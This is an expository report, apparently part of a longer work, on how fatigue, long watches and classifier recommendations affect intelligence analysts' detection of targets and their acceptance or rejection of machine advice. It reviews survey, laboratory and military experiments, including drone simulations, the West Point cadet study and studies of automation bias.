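Researchers commonly check models of this kind against simple reaction tests, such as pressing a button when a light appears. A person's score on a short test may be a poor guide to their performance during a watch. French and colleagues gave participants a 12-minute test that involved spotting a target letter, followed by a video task. Scores on the test did not correlate significantly with how well the same people did on the video. The strongest correlation was 0.38, between false alarms on the two tasks. With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and the participants were not short of sleep. Still, the results don't support using a short test in place of the real task.

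In *Performance and Psychophysiological Measures of Fatigue Effects on Aviation Related Tasks*, Wilson, Caldwell and Russell kept participants awake for a night and had them perform three tasks five times each: a reaction test, a set of simultaneous aviation tasks, and a simulated drone task. Performance declined, and the drone task is much closer to an analyst's work than a reaction test is. Even so, a unit that wanted to convert a fatigue score into missed targets would have to measure its own analysts on its own footage, at several levels of fatigue. Without those measurements, a planner can reasonably use a model to judge which of two rosters is likely to leave people more tired, but not to predict how many launchers they will miss.

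### What analysts say about their shifts

The most detailed public evidence on serving analysts comes from US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine surveys of the Distributed Common Ground System, the network of ground stations where analysts examine what drones and other aircraft collect. Respondents reported how they felt, how long they worked and how they slept, but the surveys did not count missed targets or false reports.

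*Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout, Clinical Distress* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2011 survey of 411 analysts, with an average response rate of 30% across the units. About a quarter of the analysts scored high on emotional exhaustion, compared with about one in ten of the 152 technicians who kept the same units' systems running. On a questionnaire that Air Force mental health clinics also use, 16% of analysts and 8% of technicians reported high distress. Analysts most often named long hours and low staffing as a source of stress.

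Analysts on evening or night shifts had twice the odds of high exhaustion of those who worked only days, and three times the odds of high distress. Those who worked 50 hours or more a week also had twice the odds of exhaustion. The largest difference was among analysts who slept four hours or less before work, who had about 5.5 times the odds of high exhaustion of those who slept longer (95% confidence interval about 2 to 11). Odds exaggerate differences in how common something is. If 20% of day workers were exhausted, twice the odds would mean 33% of night workers, not 40%. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the work schedules and short sleep came before the exhaustion and distress, and distressed people often sleep badly.

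Only 6% of the analysts had a low opinion of their effectiveness at work, about the same share as among the technicians. Many people who felt exhausted evidently still thought they were doing the job well. They may have been right, but nobody compared their answers with their actual performance.

*Reassessment of Self-Reported Behavioral Health Habits and Other Issues* (Prince, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger survey that the school ran in 2016. It drew 1,717 active-duty analysts, and the response rate among active-duty staff was about 33%. Of these analysts, 61% worked shifts. Among those who answered the questions about sleep, 63% usually slept for six hours or less before work and 48% did not feel adequately rested. Among analysts on shifts, 37% reported difficulty commuting because of poor sleep, compared with 20% of analysts on standard days and 9% of active-duty support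 staff on shifts. The last comparison suggests that something about the analysts' work or schedules, other than shift work itself, makes them more tired. Analysts who wrote comments about their commute said it was worst after night shifts, and some had trouble several times a week.

Shortly before the 2016 survey, the Air Force had shortened many of these shifts from 12 hours to between 8 and 10. The share of active-duty analysts working more than 50 hours a week had fallen from 30% in the previous survey to 19%, and several people wrote that they were sleeping better. But the share who slept six hours or less had barely changed from about 65%, and exhaustion was still common, at 29% of active-duty analysts. The new shifts may have been too recent to make much difference. People may also have spent most of the extra time off awake, in which case a fatigue model would predict little improvement.

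Surveys of drone crews have found similar results. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports on the school's survey of more than 800 crew members between 2009 and 2011. In it, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots, 41% of their sensor operators and 39% of their intelligence coordinators reported high stress, which the researchers linked more often to long, erratic schedules than to exposure to combat. *Pandemic Concerns, Occupational Stressors, Burnout, and Psychological Distress* (2025) also identifies workload and exhaustion as important links in a statistical model of distress among drone personnel. *Subjective and Objective Sleep and Mood Outcomes*, by Soltisz, Nicholas and colleagues, supplements questionnaires with objective measures of sleep for drone and space operators on different schedules, but its outcomes are still sleep and mood.

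About two thirds of the analysts invited to the two ground-station surveys did not answer. The most exhausted analysts may have been too busy to respond, or more eager than others to complain, so the true rates of fatigue could be higher or lower. It is reasonable to conclude that fatigue is common among analysts and worse on nights, but the surveys can't show how many errors it causes.

### Errors at night in comparable work

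Predator crews on rotating shifts work similar hours to analysts and watch similar footage. When Air Force researchers tested such crews, scores for thinking and vigilance fell during a shift, regardless of which shift the crews worked or how their shifts rotated. The tests did not measure mistakes made on missions.

Baggage screening offers a more direct measure of missed targets. *Effects of night work, sleep loss and time on task* (2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, in sets of 200 bags. The researchers recorded false alarms as well as hits. Accuracy fell during night work and after sleep loss.

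As in alert review, participants judged one cluttered image after another and decided whether each contained a threat. But a quarter of the bags held a weapon, compared with about one alert in twelve in the earlier example. No software had picked out suspicious bags in advance, and the participants were neither professional screeners nor shift workers. The experiment is good evidence that tired people find fewer objects in cluttered pictures, but weaker evidence about how many targets an experienced analyst would miss after years of working nights.

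Tired people also search more slowly. ISHN's *Lack of sleep affects job performance*, a trade-press report, describes a study lasting several weeks in which participants did visual searches more slowly between midnight and 06:00 than during the day. They also got slower as the weeks of short sleep went on, but by the end reported feeling only slightly sleepier. This is a good reason not to rely on analysts to report when they are too tired to work.

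Slower searching matters on a watch even if every decision is correct. If an analyst takes a minute over each alert in the earlier queue of 218, the queue takes about three hours and 40 minutes to clear. An analyst who works 20% more slowly needs over 40 minutes more. The participants' task only partly resembled alert review, because they had no classifier to direct their search and no customer waiting for an answer.

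Air traffic controllers have more in common with analysts on a watch, since they work rotating shifts, monitor displays and respond to software that warns of possible conflicts between aircraft. But controllers keep talking to pilots and direct the traffic they watch, whereas a video analyst often waits for something to happen. Some tests of controllers used tasks as short as three minutes, which can measure how alert someone is at a given hour but not how many conflicts they would miss.

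Radiology is closer to intelligence analysis in another way, because radiologists are professionals who look for small signs in complicated images. Hospitals can often measure errors too, because a second radiologist may reread an overnight scan the next morning, and the department can sort the disagreements by hour of shift. But a radiologist normally examines the whole scan, unlike an analyst who sees only what a classifier has flagged, and an overlooked tumour may still be visible on the stored scan the next day.

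No public study appears to have measured intelligence analysts' errors against hours on shift while a classifier assists them, though the services may have unpublished records. The Air Force could have collected similar data when it shortened its shifts, by replaying footage from the same nighttime hours before and after the change and counting the targets that analysts had missed. Prince and colleagues did call for follow-up research on the shorter shifts, but they wanted it to measure burnout.

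## Monitoring with a classifier's recommendations

Most of the people in these experiments watched without help. A classifier that points out likely targets could slow the decline in detection by reducing the analyst's searching, or speed it up by leaving the analyst less to do overall. The best evidence suggests that people's performance declines less over a long watch with accurate software than with inaccurate software. It doesn't show whether either is better than no software after the first hour, because few experiments run that long with an unaided group for comparison.

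### Two hours with four drones

In 2019, researchers mainly from the University of Central Florida and the Air Force Research Laboratory published an experiment that closely resembles alert review. They gave 131 psychology students about an hour of training, then put them in charge of four simulated drones for two hours. The drones flew their own routes. As they passed target locations, images arrived in two queues, and software recommended an answer for each image.

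In the harder task, a photograph of terrain showed between two and seven tanks. Enemy and friendly tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun-barrel length. The software drew red boxes around the tanks it classed as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm the recommendation or choose the other option. In the easier task, students counted green diamonds among other green symbols, and the software highlighted one of eight possible totals. Seven to nine images of each kind arrived every 15 minutes. Students also answered chat messages and watched for unidentified aircraft, but the researchers kept the overall pace slow to produce passive fatigue.

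The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64. Random guesses about the tanks would be right half the time. The table shows how much each group's accuracy changed from its level in the first 15 minutes, as an effect size (d). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Minutes into the session | Tanks, 60% aid | Tanks, 86.7% aid | Diamonds, 60% aid | Diamonds, 86.7% aid |
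|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.95 | −0.49 |
| 30–45 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.37 |
| 45–60 | −0.62 | −0.09 | −1.05 | −0.81 |
| 60–75 | −0.53 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| 75–90 | −1.04 | −1.02 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 90–105 | −1.99 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| 105–120 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

On the tank task, students with the less reliable aid maintained their accuracy for about 45 minutes. Their accuracy then fell for an hour, reaching its lowest point between 90 and 105 minutes, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Students with the more reliable aid had a shorter dip. The diamond task showed no lasting decline in the second hour with either aid. The drop on the tank task came later than in most watchkeeping experiments, where detection usually falls within the first half-hour. The researchers suggest that the low workload used up the students' mental capacity slowly.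 They attribute the late recovery to a burst of effort, since students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes.

Students in both groups let more images expire unopened after 45 minutes, and the group with the more accurate aid did not differ from the other in how many it neglected.

Some of the changes in the table may not be due to fatigue. Accuracy on the diamonds dropped sharply in both groups between 45 and 60 minutes and then recovered, which suggests that those images may have been harder. The researchers acknowledge that the number of images and the accuracy of the aid varied somewhat from one quarter-hour to the next. Each quarter-hour had only about eight tank images, so one more wrong recommendation lowers the aid's accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points.

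The experiment also had no group without an aid, so it supports the claim that the decline is slower with a good aid than with a poor one, but it cannot show whether the decline is slower than with no aid. The participants were untrained civilians, and the simulation supplied right and wrong answers at preset rates instead of running a real classifier. A modern classifier's errors tend to cluster on particular objects, such as a launcher with new camouflage, so an experienced analyst might learn where to distrust it. Targets were also far more common than they are on most watches.

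### Why the students confirmed fewer recommendations

Dependence, the share of recommendations that students confirmed, fell on the tank task, most steeply among students with the 60% aid. The researchers had expected it to rise, because a tired person can save effort by accepting the machine's recommendations. Students confirmed more recommendations than the aid's accuracy justified at the start, and fewer than it justified by the end.

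The researchers explain that judging the machine's advice is an extra task. As students tired, they increasingly ignored the aid to reduce their workload, even though this made their results worse.

A little algebra shows what kind of mistake this involves. Let r be the aid's accuracy, a the share of its right recommendations that students confirm, and b the share of its wrong ones that they confirm. The tank task has only two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. Then

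dependence = ra + (1 − r)b

accuracy = ra + (1 − r)(1 − b)

and adding the two gives

dependence + accuracy = 2ra + (1 − r)

If dependence and accuracy both fall while r stays the same, a must fall too, meaning that students must have been rejecting more of the right recommendations. Suppose that with the 60% aid they start by confirming 90% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, and later confirm 70% and 30%. Dependence drops from 70% to 54%. Accuracy drops from 78% to 70%, even though the students catch more of the aid's errors.

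Learning could also explain falling dependence. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, ran experiments in which people searched images for threats with the help of an alarm while also doing a tracking task. Participants used feedback on each decision to adjust how often they followed the alarm, and they moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best. Students in the drone simulation may likewise have learned that an aid that was right only 60% of the time deserved little trust. Learning explains less well why dependence also fell among students whose aid was right 86.7% of the time, since they would generally have done well to follow it.

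Drivers seem to behave differently. In a 2012 driving simulation by Neubauer and colleagues, fatigued drivers were more likely to switch the automation on. This may be because automated steering reduces a driver's work at once, while an analyst who receives a recommendation still has to open the image and choose an answer. If so, tired analysts may rely more on software that sorts their queue and pay less attention to software that recommends an answer for each item. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of software on the same watch.

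### The 70% estimate

The researchers chose accuracies of 60% and 86.7% because they lie on either side of about 70%, a well-known estimate of the accuracy below which an aid is worse than none. The estimate comes from Wickens and Dixon, who in 2007 collected experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people working alone. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, 0 if it made no significant difference, and −1 if it significantly reduced performance, with a few scores of 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Wickens and Dixon counted 20 studies, though a later review counted 16 that met their criteria.

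That review, by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, tested the figure for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, which depends partly on how many people take part. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they obtained

d = 7.11r − 4.64

where d is the improvement over working alone in standard deviations and r is the aid's accuracy. The line crosses zero at about 65%. When the team redrew the sample a million times to see how stable this crossing was, the 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%.

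The estimate is weaker than its frequent use suggests. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks, and without them the line has no crossing point to estimate. In both, participants used the aid for a secondary task, whereas reviewing alerts is an analyst's main job.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors the machine makes. One of the two studies, by Dixon and colleagues, included two aids that were each right 60% of the time. The first caught every target but raised false alarms on 80% of harmless events, and performance with it fell by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The second raised no false alarms but missed 80% of targets, and performance with it fell by one standard deviation on one measure and rose slightly on the other.

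The figure is even less useful when targets are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 video segments, the classifier is right about 98% of the time, far above any of these thresholds, yet only one alert in twelve is real. Rein and colleagues found the same problem in software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software's accuracy was above the 65% mark when they counted every harmless pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below it when they counted none. They also tested whether the share of alerts that are real predicts how much an aid helps, and found no reliable relationship.

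In more recent experiments, reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people categorised shapes with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or no aid. They worked more efficiently when the aid's cue was valid, but two levels of accuracy are too few to locate the point below which an aid is worse than none. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put that point at around 75% accuracy and add that people may keep depending on a less accurate aid even when they would do better to ignore it. Neither the original estimate nor Rein and colleagues' version accounts for time on task, so an aid that helps in the first half-hour might not help in the third hour, or the reverse.

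### Rare targets and rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues reported it in visual search in 2005 and among newly trained airport screeners in 2013. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a study of software that passes some cases to a human expert, cites this work. The volunteers who watched for cyber attacks showed a similar pattern on the fast display.

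*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect among people labelling data for software that detects rare events. As targets became more common, participants missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. Combining several people's judgements reduced most kinds of error, but not missed targets. If three people decide by majority vote, the group misses about 35% of targets when each person has a 40% chance of missing one, but about 57% when each has a 55% chance.

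A classifier makes targets more common inside the alert queue and rarer outside it. In the example of 10,000 segments, one segment in 500 holds a target before any sorting. Among the alerts, the figure is about one in twelve, so the low-prevalence effect should be weaker for an analyst who works through the queue than for one who watches everything. Among the unflagged segments, it is about one in 4,900. When an analyst watches a live feed with boxes drawn on it, the targets outside the boxes are the ones the classifier missed, and they are nearly ten times rarer than targets would be without the classifier.

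Making the classifier more accurate creates a similar problem, because its errors become rare and the analyst still has to find them. At eight tank images every 15 minutes, a classifier that is right 86.7% of the time makes about one mistake every 15 minutes, while one that is right 99% of the time makes about one every three hours. Long periods without a failure can lead people to trust a machine too much. In a 1998 experiment with software that tracked moving targets, some participants failed to recognise a reliable tracker's errors even when they received feedback.

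People also check a machine's output against other information less often as the machine improves, according to a meta-analysis by Schuler. The drop appeared to be steeper when the machine gave no alarm than when it gave one, although the evidence for that difference was marginal. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found a modest downside to this trust in better machines. Among participants who received the more transparent form of advice, those with the more reliable adviser rejected less of its wrong advice. Across the whole experiment, however, the adviser's reliability made no significant difference to how often people rejected wrong advice.

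A more accurate classifier can still leave fewer errors, even if the analyst catches a smaller share of them. Suppose an analyst catches 70% of the errors of a classifier that is right 86.7% of the time, but only 30% of the errors of one that is right 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, about 40 uncaught errors remain with the first classifier and 7 with the second. But if the analyst also rejected 2% of the second classifier's 990 correct recommendations, the review would add about 20 errors and remove only 3, so the service would do better to accept every recommendation. With this classifier, an analyst who catches 30% of the errors improves the result only if they wrongly reject fewer than about 3 correct recommendations in every 1,000.

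An aid may also become less accurate without warning, for example when an adversary changes its equipment. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* analyzes data that Tan and colleagues published in 2026, from people who inspected smartphone screens for scratches while the aid's accuracy dropped by different amounts. It estimates how large the drop must be for a 50% chance that someone reports a failure within a given period of monitoring. The paper considers machine accuracy and time in the same experiment, but it measures when people notice a failing aid rather than how many scratches they miss.

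Even an alert person would find a moderate drop in an aid's accuracy hard to notice. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the aid would make an average of four errors in 20 recommendations instead of two. But an aid still at 90% would make four or more errors in about 13% of such sets, and an aid at 80% would do so in only about 59%. At the drone simulation's pace, 20 tank images take more than half an hour to arrive. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the analyst recognises every error.

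### Waiting for something to do

The time since an analyst last had to act may matter more at a given moment than the total time spent watching. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes and judged whether an autopilot's changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and participants reacted more slowly after longer gaps.

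The team also tracked participants' eyes. People looked around the display less both late in the session and after a long gap, but other measures, including blinks and how wide the eyes were open, distinguished the two conditions. This supports treating disengagement as separate from the decline over a watch. The analysis left out changes that participants didn't respond to, about a tenth of the total, so it shows that reactions slowed but not whether people missed more changes. A minute and a half is also a short wait compared with many uneventful stretches of drone video.

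Drivers of partly automated cars wait much longer between interventions. An analysis cited in *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) found that drivers needed to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. The longest drive in the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward review lasted one hour, so researchers who wanted to observe a failure had to stage one after a fairly short wait. Drivers reported less engagement and lower workload after automated driving than after driving themselves, and they commonly responded more slowly to emergencies.

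These cars act unless the driver intervenes, whereas the tank software waited for an answer every time. Yet the students' engagement fell by 1.3 standard deviations over the two hours, at least as much as drivers' did in comparable studies. Having to click on each recommendation evidently does not keep people engaged, but a more meaningful role might. Gunn and colleagues found that detection declined during a half-hour simulated drone task, but the decline disappeared in a follow-up by Parsons and colleagues, where participants could destroy each threat they detected.

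People who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) describe something similar. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they could stay active in an exchange with an AI without really thinking about its content. Some deliberately checked less when the stakes were low or time was short, while others did not notice at the time that they were checking less. The findings are self-reported, and the participants were not watching for rare targets. These accounts still give reason to doubt that a log full of confirmations proves that somebody examined the items.

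Some designers assume that the cases a machine handles don't tire the person supervising it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes software that hands cases over to a person based partly on that person's fatigue. It simulates the person's performance as a curve that rises during a warm-up and then falls as work accumulates, and only the cases assigned to the person add to their fatigue. If supervising a machine is itself tiring or dulling, as the drone and driving results suggest, this model will underestimate the decline in performance.

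Lost sleep could also affect how well people work with a classifier's recommendations, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats as they stayed awake longer, using software that marked possible targets. Their performance did not decline, even at one in the morning, when alertness had dropped considerably. The researchers do not attribute this to the software, because they ran no sessions without it when participants were very tired. Performance also had little room to fall, because participants could barely distinguish threats from harmless objects at the start, when their hit rate and false-alarm rate were both about 80%.

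Intelligence analysts have taken part in at least one relevant test. *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts* (Wilson and Patel, 2015) describes trials at the US Army's intelligence centre in Arizona, in which analysts searched video for targets with and without a filter that rated picture quality. The organisers recorded the share of targets found and, for some participants, brain activity and eye movements. Each analyst did four ten-minute searches. In the drone simulation, students with the less reliable aid were as accurate after 40 minutes as at the start.

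## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An analyst who confirms most of a machine's recommendations may be using it sensibly or failing to check it. A supervisor can't tell which from the share of recommendations confirmed without also knowing which ones were right.

### Four outcomes

Suppose that a classifier labels an object as a missile launcher and the analyst has to accept or reject the label.

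| | Analyst follows the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Correct use: the launcher goes into the report | Algorithm aversion: the analyst dismisses a real launcher |
| Machine is wrong | Automation bias: a fuel tanker goes into the report as a launcher | Correct rejection: the analyst dismisses the tanker |

The terms "bias" and "aversion" suggest a motive, but the table shows only outcomes. An analyst who studies the picture for a minute and mistakes the tanker for a launcher is counted in the same cell as one who accepts the alert without looking. The table also covers only commission errors, because in an omission error the machine raises no alert and the analyst has no advice to follow or reject.

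Air defence crews have made both kinds of mistake with fatal results. Two accidents with the Patriot missile system killed three people in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame them partly on an error in the system's automated identification of aircraft and partly on an established practice of leaving it on its automatic settings. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988 when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, recount that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own judgement. It is less clear whether they distrusted the computer or failed to take in what it showed.

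Filling in the table requires an answer key that doesn't depend on the AI. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people labelled medical images with AI assistance. The researchers scored the results twice, against the dataset's original labels and against the consensus of expert radiologists. If the key omits the same abnormalities that the AI missed, reviewers are marked wrong for spotting them and right for accepting the AI's mistake. An intelligence service would have the same problem if it built its key from alerts that analysts had already confirmed.

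Warning people about one of these errors can increase the other. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 objects and gets 900 right. An analyst reviewing the labels accepts half of the wrong ones (50) and rejects 2% of the right ones (18). After a lecture on automation bias, the analyst accepts only 30% of the wrong labels (30) but rejects 6% of the right ones (54). The analyst's total errors rise from 68 to 84. A unit that counted only accepted wrong labels would conclude that the lecture had reduced errors.

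More generally, greater scepticism reduces the total number of errors only if

Δb / Δa > r / (1 − r)

where r is the machine's accuracy, Δb is the fall in the share of wrong labels that the analyst accepts, and Δa is the fall in the share of right ones. At 90% accuracy, the first fall has to be more than nine times as large as the second. Here it was only five times as large (20 percentage points against 4). If an accepted error does k times as much harm as a mistaken rejection, the right-hand side shrinks to r / [k(1 − r)]. With k at 2 the analyst needs a ratio of only 4.5, and the lecture was worth giving after all.

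The distinction between sensitivity and criterion applies to advice as well as to pictures. Telling analysts to trust the machine less mostly shifts their criterion, so they follow wrong advice less often but reject right advice more often. Telling them to trust it more mostly has the opposite effect.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn studied who follows a machine's advice on a military task by surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China, they sampled only city dwellers. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

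Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. They then completed ten test rounds, the second five harder than the first, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, a supposed team member offered advice after they answered, and they could then keep their answer or change it. The survey described the team member as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right, so overall it was no better than chance, although nothing in the descriptions suggested this.

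People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. A human adviser persuaded them more often than an AI when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but the AI did so more often when the adviser was described as still in testing. After advice from an AI, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

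The paper takes its title from a result about knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn built a single index from what participants knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and whether they had used it. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpreted this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

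The curve shows how readily people follow an AI, but it combines good decisions to follow with bad ones, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. A separate analysis of people who did badly in practice comes closer to measuring error. It counted only the changes of mind that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. About half of these changes were improvements among people with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

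The average practice score was also 2.65 out of 5, barely above the 2.5 that guessing would give. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice, so the experiment is a better guide to how novices treat a machine's advice than to how trained image analysts do.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part. The participants got a small amount of course credit and typically finished in 12 minutes. The team compared them with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

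The main results come from the easier test rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the trials in which the AI was wrong. Its estimates of how often participants followed wrong advice are about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

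Both pairs of figures are consistent with the same behaviour, because they have different denominators. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included advice from an AI. That should give about 1,560 trials for the civilians and 524 for the cadets. The headline percentages use totals of 1,592 and 516, so they evidently include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. People can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. Those were about half of the rounds with advice, so the rates roughly double when only those rounds are counted.

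| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| As a share of wrong advice, if half was wrong | about 18% | about 8% |
| Model estimate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| As a share of right advice, if half was right | about 90% | about 89% |

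The model used 870 trials, somewhat fewer than half of the combined total, probably because some people skipped questions whose answers were used in the model. For an analyst's supervisor, 8% and 18% are the useful figures, since they estimate how often a person accepts the machine's advice when that advice is wrong.

The last row can't measure aversion, because it would mean that people refused correct advice nine times out of ten. Kahn and colleagues probably counted every unchanged answer as a rejection, even when the participant had the right answer before seeing the advice. They write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But advice that is right at random contradicts people about half the time, however skilled they are, so this filter would have left roughly 800 civilian trials and 260 cadet trials.

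The cadets averaged 77% in practice and the civilians 52%. If their first answers in the test rounds were as accurate as in practice, about 200 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" and 415 of the civilians' 718 came from people who already agreed with the AI. When their first answer was wrong, the cadets would then have refused right advice about half the time, and the civilians about four times in five. This is a rough estimate, because the test rounds had a time limit and practice did not. Still, the near tie at 45% is not evidence that the two groups were equally averse to the AI's advice, or that people reject right advice more often than they follow wrong advice, as the paper concludes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

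The difference in following wrong advice looks more solid, and it remained when the statistical model controlled for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education, which at West Point includes instruction in AI, may explain the difference by making cadets better judges of when to rely on a machine, but they say they can't prove it. Background in AI made no significant difference in the model, which counts somewhat against that explanation. Cadets did respond to evidence of quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

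The civilians answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying an aircraft takes no technical knowledge. But people's attitudes toward advice from an AI could also have changed in those three years. Repeating the survey with civilians today would show whether the time gap affected the comparison.

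The design also could not measure omission errors. In rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so there was no way to tell whether the lack of advice had made them less vigilant. Omission errors may be the more serious kind for an analyst who sees only alerts.

### A replica of a targeting system

The largest experiments with serving personnel point towards aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the results. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

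*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants assessed intelligence about possible targets and decided whether to approve a strike. They approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and the gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

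Aversion has a different meaning here than in the four-cell table, because the experiments compared recommendations from a person with recommendations from software, rather than right recommendations with wrong ones. To use invented figures, officers who approved 95% of the strikes a person recommended and 85% of those the software recommended would count as averse to the software while approving most of what it proposed. A lower approval rate could also be an improvement, if many of the recommendations were bad. The experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not defer to a machine just because it is a machine, but much weaker evidence about whether they would notice its mistakes.

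Adding explanation changed the result. When participants received more detailed information about the target, the gap between human and machine sources disappeared, according to Shereshevsky. The abstract makes the more cautious claim that explanation reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. For oversight, what matters is whether people became more willing to accept good recommendations, bad ones or both, and a comparison of approval rates can't answer that. (How to design explanations that help people reject the bad ones is a question of interface design, which comes later.)

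Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. He presents it as a reason to test the common assumption that commanders will rubber-stamp whatever an AI proposes. He thinks legal and ethical scholars have repeated that assumption without much evidence.

Much of that worry comes from reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports, operators approved targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and say that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had decided to accept. If officers have standing orders to accept any recommendation above a certain score, an officer who accepts a wrong one is obeying the rules, and training individuals to be more sceptical wouldn't solve the problem.

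Other experiments, reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, found neither bias nor aversion. AI-generated information made no detectable difference, good or bad, to battlefield decisions. The researchers suggest this was because people were confident enough in what they could see for themselves. They warn against concluding that AI would have no effect in real operations.

### Ten tables of emissions data

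*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies to find people accepting a machine's errors, though it did not involve the military. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, the workers saw a table and a figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

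All participants saw the same ten tables. The first three suggestions were correct for half of the participants and wrong for the other half. Four of the last seven were wrong for everyone, and only those last seven counted towards the results. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest could just mark it as incorrect.

People who had to do this small amount of extra work, supplying a value, rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions. They missed more of its errors but also overturned fewer of its correct answers. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The lecture in the earlier example had the opposite effect, with fewer errors missed but more correct answers overturned.

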